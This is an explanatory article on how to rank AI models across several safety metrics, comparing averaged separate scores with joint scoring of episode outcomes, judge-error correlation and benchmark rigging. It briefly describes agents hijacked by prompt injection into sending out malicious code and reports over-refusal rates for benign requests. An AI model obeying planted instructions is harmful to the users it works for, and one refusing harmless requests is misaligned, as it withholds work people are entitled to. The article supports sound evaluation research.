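# How scoring many safety metrics jointly changes which AI model looks safest

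## Safety metrics, correlation and scoring rules

AI companies test a language model for safety before they release it, and outside researchers run their own tests. Some tests measure whether the model helps with dangerous requests. Others measure whether it refuses harmless ones, or whether a stranger can hijack it while it works for someone else. People choosing a model tend to want to know which is safest, so an evaluator has to turn many results into a single ranking. The evaluator can score each quantity separately and then combine the scores, or can look at the outcomes together, including whether failures tend to happen at the same time. The two methods can rank different models first.

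### What a safety metric measures

A metric is one measured quantity, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers, and it can yield several metrics.

The most familiar kind of safety metric measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report released with the model in September, gives a "harmless response rate", which is the share of harmful prompts, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, on which the model's answer did not help with the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product places before the user's words). The earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%.

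A model could reach 100% on that metric by refusing everything, so evaluators also count how often it refuses benign requests. Anthropic found an over-refusal rate of 0% for Fable 5.1 and 0.09% for Opus 5. Opus 5 is ahead on harmlessness, and Fable 5.1 is very slightly ahead on over-refusal. On the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt is in place, Fable 5.1 leads on both (99.53% against 98.54% harmless, 0.34% against 0.47% over-refusal), so the comparison depends on how the models are deployed. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

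The remaining kind concerns agents, models that act on a user's behalf by reading web pages, emails and files. An attacker can plant instructions in that material, which is called prompt injection. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks, on 22 models and defined robustness as one minus the share of attacks that succeed. They counted only valid outputs, which made up between 38.7% and 100% of each model's total, so at least one model's score is based on well under half the items.

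Metrics like these can conflict sharply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often.

Orientation is the choice of which end of a metric counts as better. A harmless response rate should be high and an over-refusal rate low, so averaging the two as they stand would reward a model for refusing harmless questions. Wang and colleagues orient every score so that higher means better or safer. They subtract failure rates from 100%, so Opus 5's over-refusal rate of 0.09% becomes a benign-answer rate of 99.91%. The scores below follow the same convention, except where a number is plainly a failure rate. Orientation also determines the sign of a correlation. Reversing one of two metrics changes a correlation of −0.7 to +0.7 without any change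 in the models' behavior.

### Marginal and joint distributions

Suppose an evaluator runs two agents through 100 episodes each. In every episode, the user makes a harmful request and the agent reads a web page containing an injected instruction. Both agents resist the injection in 90 episodes and refuse the harmful request in 80. The invented counts below show how much the agents can still differ in how often they do both in the same episode.

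| | Model A refuses | Model A complies | Model B refuses | Model B complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists the injection | 80 | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Follows the injection | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

The marginal distribution of a metric is its totals, here 80 refusals and 20 failures to refuse, whatever happened with the injection. The joint distribution is the four inner cells, which also show which outcomes occurred together. A marginal score uses only each metric's totals, so it cannot distinguish A from B. For example, averaging the two pass rates gives 85% for both. A joint score can use the inner cells as well.

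Even then, a joint score needs some view of which combinations of failures do harm, because the cells alone do not determine which model is safer. If any failure spoils an episode, model A looks better, since it has at least one failure in 20 episodes and model B has at least one in 30. But if serious damage needs both failures, as when an agent agrees to write malicious code and then obeys a stranger's instruction to send it out, model B looks better, since model A does that damage in 10 episodes and model B in none.

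An evaluator also needs both outcomes from the same episode to fill in the inner cells. AgentDojo, another injection benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran, provides this because it scores security and usefulness on the same items. Anthropic's harmful and benign prompts are separate sets, and no single prompt can yield both a harmless response to a harmful request and an over-refusal, so an evaluator can't build such a table for that pair of metrics.

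### What correlation can mean

Dependence is any relation between outcomes that cannot be seen from their separate distributions, and it is usually measured by correlation. In writing about AI tests, "correlation" refers to at least three relations, which arise in different ways and affect a ranking differently.

One kind of correlation is across models, where models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, accounting for how difficult each item was and how well it distinguished between models, and then correlated the abilities over the 134 models with complete data. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively,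 at between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether a model answers benign requests that look dangerous. Higher scores are better on all these benchmarks, so the negative correlations reflect a real trade-off among those models, in which the ones that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more benign ones.

A ranking can mislead if it counts one trait twice. In a plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, strictness about refusing gets roughly two thirds of the weight and truthfulness one third, because the first two both reward refusing. Economists face the same problem when they build composites, which are single numbers made from several indicators. *Chapter 6 Weights*, on constructing an index of inclusive growth, warns of "double counting" when indicators share a common driver, and points out that leaving indicators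 unweighted is itself a way of weighting them.

But a correlation across models depends on which models are in the sample. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared over-refusal with harmful compliance (producing unsafe content in answer to a toxic prompt) in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.032). With 21 models, a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to +0.41, so chance alone does not easily explain the difference from the OR-Bench-Hard figures. The models and prompts differ, and the marking may also play a part. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same answers, the judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.356), and noise of that size tends to hide a correlation. When Wang and colleagues had seven models, recognising harmless agent records as harmless seemed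 to trade off against refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of 0.5 or more in one direction or the other.

Correlation within one model is a different matter: here a single model's failures coincide in the same episode, as model A's do. If a model fails one test with probability p and another with probability q, and the correlation between the failures is r, the chance that it fails both is

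pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With failure rates of 10% and 20%, the probability that both failures occur in the same episode is 0.02 + 0.12r, where r is the correlation between them. If the failures are independent, they coincide in 2% of episodes. They coincide in 10% of model A's episodes, which corresponds to r = 0.67, and in none of model B's, which corresponds to r = −0.17. The probability of both failures can therefore range from 0 to 10% without any change in the separate failure rates.

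In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) put the same questions to small language models between 30 and 100 times and looked for groups of questions that came out right or wrong together. No such groups appeared in the twelve runs where every answer had its own random seed. They did appear in the three runs where all the questions in one pass shared a seed or shared the worked examples at the top of the prompt. A model's knowledge does not change from one pass to the next, so only something shared within a pass can make two questions fail together. These were ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, not safety tests, and Ali's simulations showed that the method would usually miss a cluster as small as nine questions. Still, an agent's episode is more like the shared-prompt runs than the independent ones, since each step builds on the same context. This is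 a reason to expect some failures to coincide in agent tests, but the study did not measure whether they do.

The last relation is correlation in measurement error. Most safety benchmarks with open-ended answers now rely on a judge, a language model that marks other models' answers, so a quirk in the judge affects every score it produces. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one judge mark six models' answers to HarmBench under twelve wordings of the same instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Because the shifts are unequal, models with similar rates can swap ranks. GLM-5 looks worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) but better under another (15.0% against 16.8%). DeepSeek V3 had the highest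 harmful-response rate under all twelve wordings.

More test items do not cure this, because the same quirk marks the new items too. Nor does adding judges help as much as it should. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges choosing the better of two answers and found an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. The number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is

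n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5.

An evaluator who treats all ten votes as independent evidence will be overconfident. In the worst-affected category, 28% of the test panels showed a statistically significant gap only when the analysis treated the votes as independent, compared with at most 2% in mathematics. Better judges did not solve the problem, since three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90% of the time but their errors still correlated at 0.56.

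Random marking errors are much less of a threat. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety across countries, included 1,000 simulations with randomly flipped labels, and the model rankings barely changed (average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with the original). *XL-SafetyBench* adds that this does not rule out systematic bias, the kind a shared judge would introduce. A shared answer format can also introduce systematic bias. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety varied between multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The marking program matters even where no judge is involved. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* recounts how, in 2025, Hugging Face repaired the answer-reading code for a mathematics test on its public leaderboard of language models. Some models moved more than 200 places overall even though the models themselves had not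 changed.

### Forecasts and scoring rules

Weather and economic forecasters have argued about separate and joint scoring for much longer than AI evaluators have, and they have precise terms for it. A probabilistic forecast F assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. Once the outcome y is known, a scoring rule S(F, y) gives the forecast a number. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) treats lower scores as better, whereas higher is better for safety metrics. Some authors score forecasts with the opposite sign, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses.

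A good scoring rule should not tempt a forecaster to say anything but what they believe. Suppose the outcome Y really follows the distribution G. The rule is proper if

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)]

for every possible forecast F and every G, where E is the average over outcomes drawn from G. No other forecast can then expect to beat the true one. The rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches that minimum.

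Some scoring rules that look sensible are not proper. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of success, and the score is the distance between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. An honest forecast of 0.7 scores 0.42 on average, while a forecast of 1 scores 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Squaring the distance makes the rule proper, and the honest forecast then averages 0.21 against 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

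For a quantity that can take many values, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and what happened. Subtracting the second term, which measures the forecast's spread, avoids penalizing a forecaster twice for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster expects either 2 or 4 successful attacks in the next hundred attempts, with equal probability, and 3 succeed. Both possible values miss by 1, so the first term is 1. Two draws from the forecast are equal half the time and differ by 2 the other half, so their average distance is 1, and the second term is half of that, 0.5. The CRPS is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 attacks. A rival who predicted exactly 4 scores 1, because the CRPS of a single-value forecast is its absolute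 error. If 4 attacks had succeeded, the rival would have scored a perfect 0 and the first forecaster 0.5 again.

The CRPS scores forecasts of a single variable. For several variables, a forecaster can add up the CRPS for each, but Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, point out that this sum cannot identify the correlation structure. A forecast of model A's table and a forecast of model B's table will get the same total whatever happens, because their marginal distributions are the same. Joint scores such as the energy score and the variogram score are designed to take correlation into account.

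A benchmark score such as Fable 5.1's 94.67% measures what the model did, without anyone having to state a probability beforehand. Only rules for scoring stated beliefs can be proper or improper, so the terms don't apply to an average of refusal rates. To use S(F, y) on a safety test, someone would first have to issue a distribution F for the results.

### Three positions on ranking

Some evaluators would score each metric separately and rank models by a weighted mean. Others would score the outcomes of each episode together, so that a model whose failures combine into something worse can rank differently from one whose failures occur separately. A third group, including Al Hasan and Biswas, would publish the dimensions side by side without combining them into a single safety number.

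## The case for averaging separate scores

The simplest way to rank models on several safety metrics is to average their scores. Stanford's public safety leaderboard does this. Some of the more elaborate rules researchers have proposed are also averages, but of ranks or wins instead of scores.

### How evaluation suites average now

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is an open-source testing framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five benchmarks for the framework's safety leaderboard. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests both consist of harmful requests, and those in SimpleSafetyTests are deliberately blunt. AnthropicRedTeam contains conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers, and BBQ asks multiple-choice questions that invite social stereotypes. XSTest mixes harmful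 prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

Each of the five benchmarks is scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and the composite is the unweighted mean of the five scores. The BBQ score is the fraction of answers that are correct. For the other four benchmarks, two language models score each answer and HELM averages their scores.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of six models as they stood in November 2025.

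| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
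| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Even with equal weights, HarmBench has far more influence on the ranking than the other benchmarks. Its scores differ by as much as 0.58 between models, while no other benchmark's scores differ by more than 0.08. HarmBench can therefore separate two models' means by up to 0.116, and SimpleSafetyTests by at most 0.016. Ranking the models by mean gives the same order as ranking them by HarmBench alone, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick swap places. Kaiyom and colleagues noted in 2024 that the top models' high scores suggested saturation and that the suite needed harder tests.

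HELM also publishes all requests and responses, which Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) describes as standard on all HELM leaderboards. Stanford AIMS Lab's data pages *XSTest* and *SimpleSafetyTests* offer item-level results from the safety leaderboard for 81 models, on 450 and 100 prompts respectively. Each benchmark makes up a fifth of the composite, so one SimpleSafetyTests prompt counts 4.5 times as much as one XSTest prompt.

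Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM has added no new evaluations since June 1, 2026, so newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 have no HELM Safety score.

Averaging also happens inside single metrics. Anthropic's harmless response rate pools several languages, so a weakness in one can disappear into the total.

### What the formulas reward

An aggregation rule decides how far a good score on one metric can make up for a bad score on another. Take an invented model C that scores 90, 90 and 30 on three metrics, and a steadier model D that scores 70 on all three. For scores x₁ to xₘ on m metrics, the common rules give:

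| Rule | Formula | Model C (90, 90, 30) | Model D (70, 70, 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + … + xₘ) / m | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₘ)^(1/m) | 62.4 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean | m / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₘ) | 54 | 70 |
| Minimum | smallest of x₁, …, xₘ | 30 | 70 |
| Mean win rate | share of metrics won against each rival, averaged over rivals | 67% | 33% |

C and D tie on the arithmetic mean, because C's 20-point lead on each of two metrics offsets its 40-point deficit on the third. D ranks first on the geometric and harmonic means, which penalize low scores more heavily, and on the minimum, which depends only on the lowest score. C ranks first on mean win rate, because it wins two of the three metrics and the size of its loss doesn't matter.

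None of these rules is right for every case. The arithmetic mean is suitable when total harm is a sum of one term per metric (an additive loss). The next section covers when that condition holds.

### Why win rate and average rank agree

Mean win rate and average rank always put models in the same order. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) prove this in an appendix to *fev-bench*, their benchmark of 100 tasks for comparing time series forecasting models.

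Suppose M models take part, and look at one model on one task. Let L be the number of rivals that do better and T the number that tie. If tied models share the average of the positions they occupy, then

rank = 1 + L + T/2.

The model beats the remaining M − 1 − L − T rivals. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate on the task is

(M − 1 − L − T/2) / (M − 1) = 1 − (rank − 1) / (M − 1).

Averaging both sides over tasks gives

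mean win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1).

Mean win rate falls linearly as the average rank number rises, so a model with a better average rank always has a higher mean win rate. In the HELM Safety table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks 2nd, joint 1st (counted as 1.5), 1st, joint 3rd (3.5) and 5th. Its average rank is 2.6, which gives a mean win rate of 1 − (2.6 − 1)/5 = 68%.

Shchur and colleagues extend the result to Bradley–Terry scores, which many chatbot leaderboards use. The method gives each AI model a strength score, and the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Ranking models by these scores again gives the same order as ranking them by win rates, provided that every model faces every other on the same tasks. A leaderboard that compares some pairs more often than others does not meet that condition.

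All these rules ignore the size of a win. On fev-bench, a statistical method called AutoETS has a slightly higher win rate than LightGBM, a machine-learning method (33.0% against 31.8%). But AutoETS's errors are on average about 27% larger than a simple baseline's, while LightGBM's are 21% smaller. For the same reason, a safety evaluator who ranked by win rate could put a model with rare but severe failures above one with milder failures.

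### Why evaluators average

Anyone can recompute an arithmetic mean. A reader can calculate all six means in the HELM Safety table from the five columns of scores beside them, and a reader who doubts those scores can check the individual answers.

The weights are just as open, so someone who thinks HarmBench deserves 60% of the weight instead of 20% can redo the sum in a minute. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick would still be level, now at 0.78. Common weights also prevent any model from being scored mainly on its best test. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) scores how efficiently 39 organisations use AI. Its main method instead gives each organisation the weights that maximise that organisation's score. Seven of the 39 got a perfect score, several with almost all the weight on a single metric.

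Averaging also works when benchmarks share no items. The five HELM Safety benchmarks have separate prompts, so evaluators can't score them jointly, but they can still average the scores and include results from any other tester who uses a comparable scale.

The statistical argument for averaging is that it needs less data than joint scoring. If a model passes 90% of 100 independent prompts, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The mean of five such rates has a standard error of 3/√5, or about 1.3 points, if their errors are independent. The errors are not independent when one judge marks several of the tests.

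An evaluation yields much less data on each joint outcome than on each separate metric. Five pass/fail metrics have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so 100 episodes supply about three per combination on average. If two particular failures coincide in 2% of episodes, an evaluator can expect to see two cases in 100, and the estimated rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. A test of that size can barely measure the rate, even though the rate may matter a great deal.

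*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) compared ordinary scores such as accuracy with Bradley–Terry rankings and found the ordinary scores more reliable for overall rankings. One test simulated three models that guessed at random. Accuracy correctly gave all three 0.5, while Bradley–Terry favoured the model that had been compared more often.

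In another test, Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of each altered model's texts. These models fell to near the bottom on two scores based on distance from a correct text, but hardly moved in the Bradley–Terry ranking. They count this partly in favour of pairwise comparison, because it can identify a good model that makes a few bad mistakes. For safety, averaging separate scores is probably better, since a few very bad outputs may be the whole concern. But averaging only helps if the underlying metric measures how bad each answer is, because a pass/fail metric gives catastrophic and mildly harmful answers the same zero.

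### How a third model can change the order of two others

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's rankings into one, and its results apply to leaderboards if benchmarks are treated as voters and models as candidates. One long-standing requirement is that the order of two candidates should not depend on which other candidates are running. Win rate and average rank violate this requirement, as the HELM Safety scores show.

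The table below starts with three of the models and adds the others one at a time. The win rates are recalculated from the published two-decimal scores.

| Models compared | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 40% |
| With Grok-4 added | 57% | 60% |
| With Llama 4 Maverick added as well | 60% | 60% |
| With DeepSeek R1 added as well | 68% | 60% |

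Adding Grok-4 moves Gemini ahead of Claude, although neither model's answers have changed and Grok-4 has the lowest mean of the six. Gemini beats Grok-4 on all five benchmarks, while Claude beats it on four and loses XSTest by 0.96 to 0.97, a gap of four or five prompts. Adding Llama 4 Maverick then ties Gemini and Claude, and adding DeepSeek R1 puts Claude back in front. The two models' arithmetic means stay at 0.97 and 0.91 throughout.

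HELM initially used mean win rate because its tasks had different metrics, and averaging quantities on different scales is hard to justify, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, its Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores because win rates depended on which models were included and were sensitive to tiny differences in score.

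The switch brought the scale problem back. On a leaderboard for long documents, Stanford CRFM (2025) averaged five tasks with equal weight. The models' scores for summarising novels, which measure overlap with a reference summary, ranged from 0.110 to 0.176, while their scores on one question-answering task ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. Summarising could therefore contribute at most 0.013 to the difference between two models' averages, while the question-answering task could contribute up to 0.064. Safety metrics are often all percentages, which makes the problem harder to see but doesn't remove it, because one point of over-refusal and one point of help with weapons are not the same amount of harm.

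A further objection applies to any ranking built from one comparison at a time. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, describes two groups of users choosing among six models, a to f. In the first group, 60% rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second group has a wider mix of tastes, but for every pair of models, its users split in the same proportions as the first group. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard must therefore give both groups the same ranking, from a to f.

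If each user tries the top three models, everyone in the second group finds their favourite among them, but 40% of users in the first group find only the three models they like least. This happens because the same people in the first group are outvoted every time, a kind of dependence that the separate totals for each pair don't show. Haghtalab and colleagues propose leaderboards that keep a large minority's favourites near the top. Safety evaluators face a similar problem when a model fails the same users on one test after another.

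### How many benchmarks a developer must train on

Developers can also game an average by training a model on the test questions, which can raise its score without making it safer. Gordienko and colleagues asked how many benchmarks a developer would need to train on to reach first place.

Under the arithmetic mean there is an exact answer. Let m be the number of benchmarks and Δ the gap between the target model's mean and the leader's. Let G₍₁₎ ≥ G₍₂₎ ≥ … be the most the target could gain on each benchmark, sorted from largest to smallest. The number the developer needs is the smallest k for which

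G₍₁₎ + G₍₂₎ + … + G₍ₖ₎ ≥ m × Δ.

The target has to make up m × Δ points in total, and a point on any benchmark raises the mean equally, so training on the benchmarks with the most room for improvement closes the gap with the fewest benchmarks. If perfect scores on every benchmark would not close the gap, no k exists.

On HELM Safety, GPT-5's five scores add up to 4.91 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 4.57, a gap of 0.34. A perfect HarmBench score would add 0.35 to Gemini's total. By the formula, Gemini would need to train on only that benchmark to overtake GPT-5, though rounding in the published scores could reverse the 0.01 margin. Grok-4 trails GPT-5 by 0.72. Its largest possible gains on individual benchmarks are 0.60, 0.08 and 0.06, so it would need to train on three.

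Under mean win rate, Gemini would need to improve on two benchmarks to overtake GPT-5. Perfect HarmBench answers alone would raise it to 18 wins out of 25, with GPT-5 at 19, because a wide win counts no more than a narrow one.

Gordienko and colleagues ran the same calculation on two sets of capability tests, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks). They took each model in turn as the target and assumed that training on a test produces a perfect score. The table gives the number of tests that the median model would need to train on. "Pairwise majority" requires the target to match or beat each rival on at least half the tests.

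| Rule | MMLU, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest method to rig on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The arithmetic mean is clearly the easiest to rig on MMLU, but on BIG-Bench Hard it is slightly harder to rig than the median and pairwise majority. The difference between methods also seems smaller among models already near the top, whose developers have the most to gain from cheating. On MMLU, 14% of models could reach first place with five subjects or fewer under the mean, compared with 5% under win rate, though both figures are very uncertain because there are only 22 models.

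Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This gives little practical protection because real suites are small enough for standard software to find the answer, which is how the researchers filled in the table.

### The averagers' reply

Defenders of the mean can point out that the calculation overstates how easy cheating is. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that leaked questions may improve a score only partly, and that training on them may lower the scores on other tests. Such a loss is quite likely in safety suites, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and XSTest penalises needless refusals. Gemini's margin of 0.01 would vanish if training on HarmBench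 lowered its XSTest score by a single point.

The calculation also assumes a fixed list of models. Under mean win rate, someone can change the order of the models on a leaderboard by adding or removing others, as Grok-4's arrival did for Claude and Gemini. A company that releases many versions of its models might do this without training on any test. Under the arithmetic mean, adding or removing models can't change the order of the rest, so it isn't obvious which rule is safer when both kinds of gaming are possible.

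Keeping test prompts secret would help stop developers from training on them, but it would weaken one of the best arguments for averaging, which is that outsiders can check the scores. HELM's published prompts allow that checking, but they also give developers the questions. An evaluator could keep the prompts private and publish only pass/fail results for each item. Readers could then recompute the mean, but they couldn't check whether each answer was marked correctly.

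Another reply is that the choice of tests can matter as much as the rule that combines them. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on a second version of HarmBench, in which an automated attack had added text to the prompts to break the models' safeguards. Scores fell by an average of 25.9%, and GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third place to sixth. Combining scores from the original prompts in a different way could not have revealed these changes.

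Many people who favour averaging would accept a more complicated rule if its benefits justified the complexity. Wong and colleagues keep an equal-weights mean alongside their flexible method to check this. If the two rank organisations almost identically, they consider the extra complexity hard to justify. By the same standard, joint scoring would have to change the order of some models because of failures that cannot be seen in the separate scores.

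## The case for scoring outcomes jointly

Averaging totals each metric over all episodes and then combines the totals. Joint scoring reverses the order, first combining the outcomes within each episode to judge how bad that episode was, and then averaging over episodes. The results can differ so much that a model with the better total on every metric is rated less safe under joint scoring.

### Four invented models

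Suppose an evaluator runs four new models through many episodes and applies two safety checks to each episode. Models A, B and C fail each check in 10% of episodes. A always fails both checks in the same episodes, B never fails both in the same episode, and C's failures on one check are independent of its failures on the other. Model D fails each check in 8% of episodes and never fails both in the same episode.

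| Model | Fails check 1 | Fails check 2 | Fails at least one | Fails both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| D | 8% | 8% | 16% | 0% |

The share of episodes with at least one failure is the sum of the two failure rates minus the share with both failures, because adding the rates counts those episodes twice.

D beats A on both metrics, so it also ranks above A on the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the minimum and the win rate. But at least one failure occurs in 16% of D's episodes, compared with 10% of A's. As with the earlier pair of agents, A is safer if any failure spoils an episode, while D is safer if damage occurs only when both failures happen in the same episode.

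Adding checks widens the range of possible overall failure rates. A model that fails each of five checks in 10% of episodes could fail at least one check in anywhere from 10% to 50% of episodes. If the failures were independent, the rate would be 41%.

### When separate totals are enough

Let F₁ be 1 when a model fails the first check and 0 when it passes, and define F₂ in the same way for the second. Under an additive loss, each failure does a fixed amount of harm, w₁ or w₂, whatever else happens in the episode:

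L = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂.

If the failure rates are p and q, the expected harm per episode is

E[L] = w₁p + w₂q.

This is linearity of expectation, meaning that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are related. Expected harm here does not depend on how often the failures coincide, so A, B and C do the same expected harm and D does less. This is the best reply from people who favor averaging, because under an additive loss a joint score is harder to estimate and cannot improve the ranking by expected harm.

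To see when the reply fails, add a term for the two failures happening together:

L = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + cF₁F₂, so E[L] = w₁p + w₂q + c × P(both).

Every loss on two pass/fail checks has this form if an episode with no failures does no harm. If one failure does all the harm and a second adds none, w₁ = w₂ = 1 and c = −1. If harm occurs only when both checks fail, w₁ = w₂ = 0 and c = 1. Dependence between the failures affects expected harm whenever c is not zero.

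If each failure alone does one unit of harm, A's expected harm is 0.20 + 0.10c and D's is 0.16. A is safer if c is below −0.4, which means that a second failure in the same episode adds less than 60% of the harm of the first. The value of c has to come from a judgement of how much failures harm the people affected.

An additive loss is reasonable for a suite like HELM Safety, whose benchmarks have separate prompts, because a needless refusal to one user does not usually make a harmful answer to another user worse. An additive loss is much less reasonable for an agent that handles a whole transaction, where one forbidden step can make the rest worthless.

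An evaluator who averages metrics could also include "at least one failure" as a separate metric, but that would be joint scoring because it combines the outcomes within each episode.

### Comparing whole distributions

With graded metrics instead of pass/fail checks, an evaluator can look at the whole spread of a model's scores, including the worst ones. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this, developed at IBM Research, that uses stochastic dominance, an idea borrowed from finance.

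Take one metric on which higher is better, and let X and Y be the scores of two models on a random test item. X dominates Y in the first order if

P(X ≤ t) ≤ P(Y ≤ t) for every score t.

Model X dominates model Y if X is never more likely than Y to score at or below any given value. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then prefer X, but the condition is demanding. Suppose a steady model scores 70 on every item, while an erratic one scores 50 on half the items and 90 on the other half. Neither dominates, because the steady model scores higher on the first half and lower on the second.

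Second-order dominance settles such cases for people who dislike risk. It compares models by the average of their worst 1% of scores, their worst 10%, their worst half, and so on up to all scores. One model dominates another if its average is at least as high for every such share. The steady model dominates here because it averages 70 on any share, while the erratic model averages 50 on its worst half and reaches 70 only when all its scores are included.

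Real models seldom satisfy either condition at every point, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how far a comparison falls short. Let Q be the score at each percentile for first-order dominance, or the running total of the scores up to that percentile for second-order dominance. The violation ratio of X over Y is

∫ max(0, Q_Y − Q_X)² / ∫ (Q_Y − Q_X)².

It is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. For the steady model against the erratic one, it is 0.5 in the first order and 0 in the second.

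To rank many models, Nitsure and colleagues average each model's violation ratio over all its rivals, where a lower average is better. They then compare every pair of models using a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test results with replacement to estimate how much the difference between two averages could vary by chance. Because there are many pairs, each test has to meet a stricter standard of significance. A Borda count then ranks the models by how many of these tests they win. Because each average depends on the model's rivals, adding a model can in principle change the order of two others, as it can under mean win rate.

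### Combining metrics within each answer

Everything so far applies to one metric. With several metrics, we could rank the models on each and then merge the rankings, but that is still marginal scoring. Nitsure and colleagues instead give each answer a single number that combines its scores on all the metrics, which they call a metrics portfolio, and test for dominance on that number.

The method first puts the metrics on a common scale. For each metric, it pools all the models' answers and replaces each score with u, the share of pooled answers that score lower. An answer with u = 0.9 beats 90% of the pool on that metric. The method then combines the shares in one of two ways.

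The "independent copula" portfolio is a weighted geometric mean,

R = u₁^λ₁ × u₂^λ₂ × … × u_N^λ_N,

where the weights λ sum to 1. The "empirical copula" portfolio is the share of pooled answers that score lower on every metric at once. Consider an answer that beats half the pool on each of two metrics. Its independent portfolio score is 0.5 in all cases. Its empirical score is 0.5 if the metrics rise and fall together perfectly, 0.25 if they are unrelated, and 0 if they are exactly opposed.

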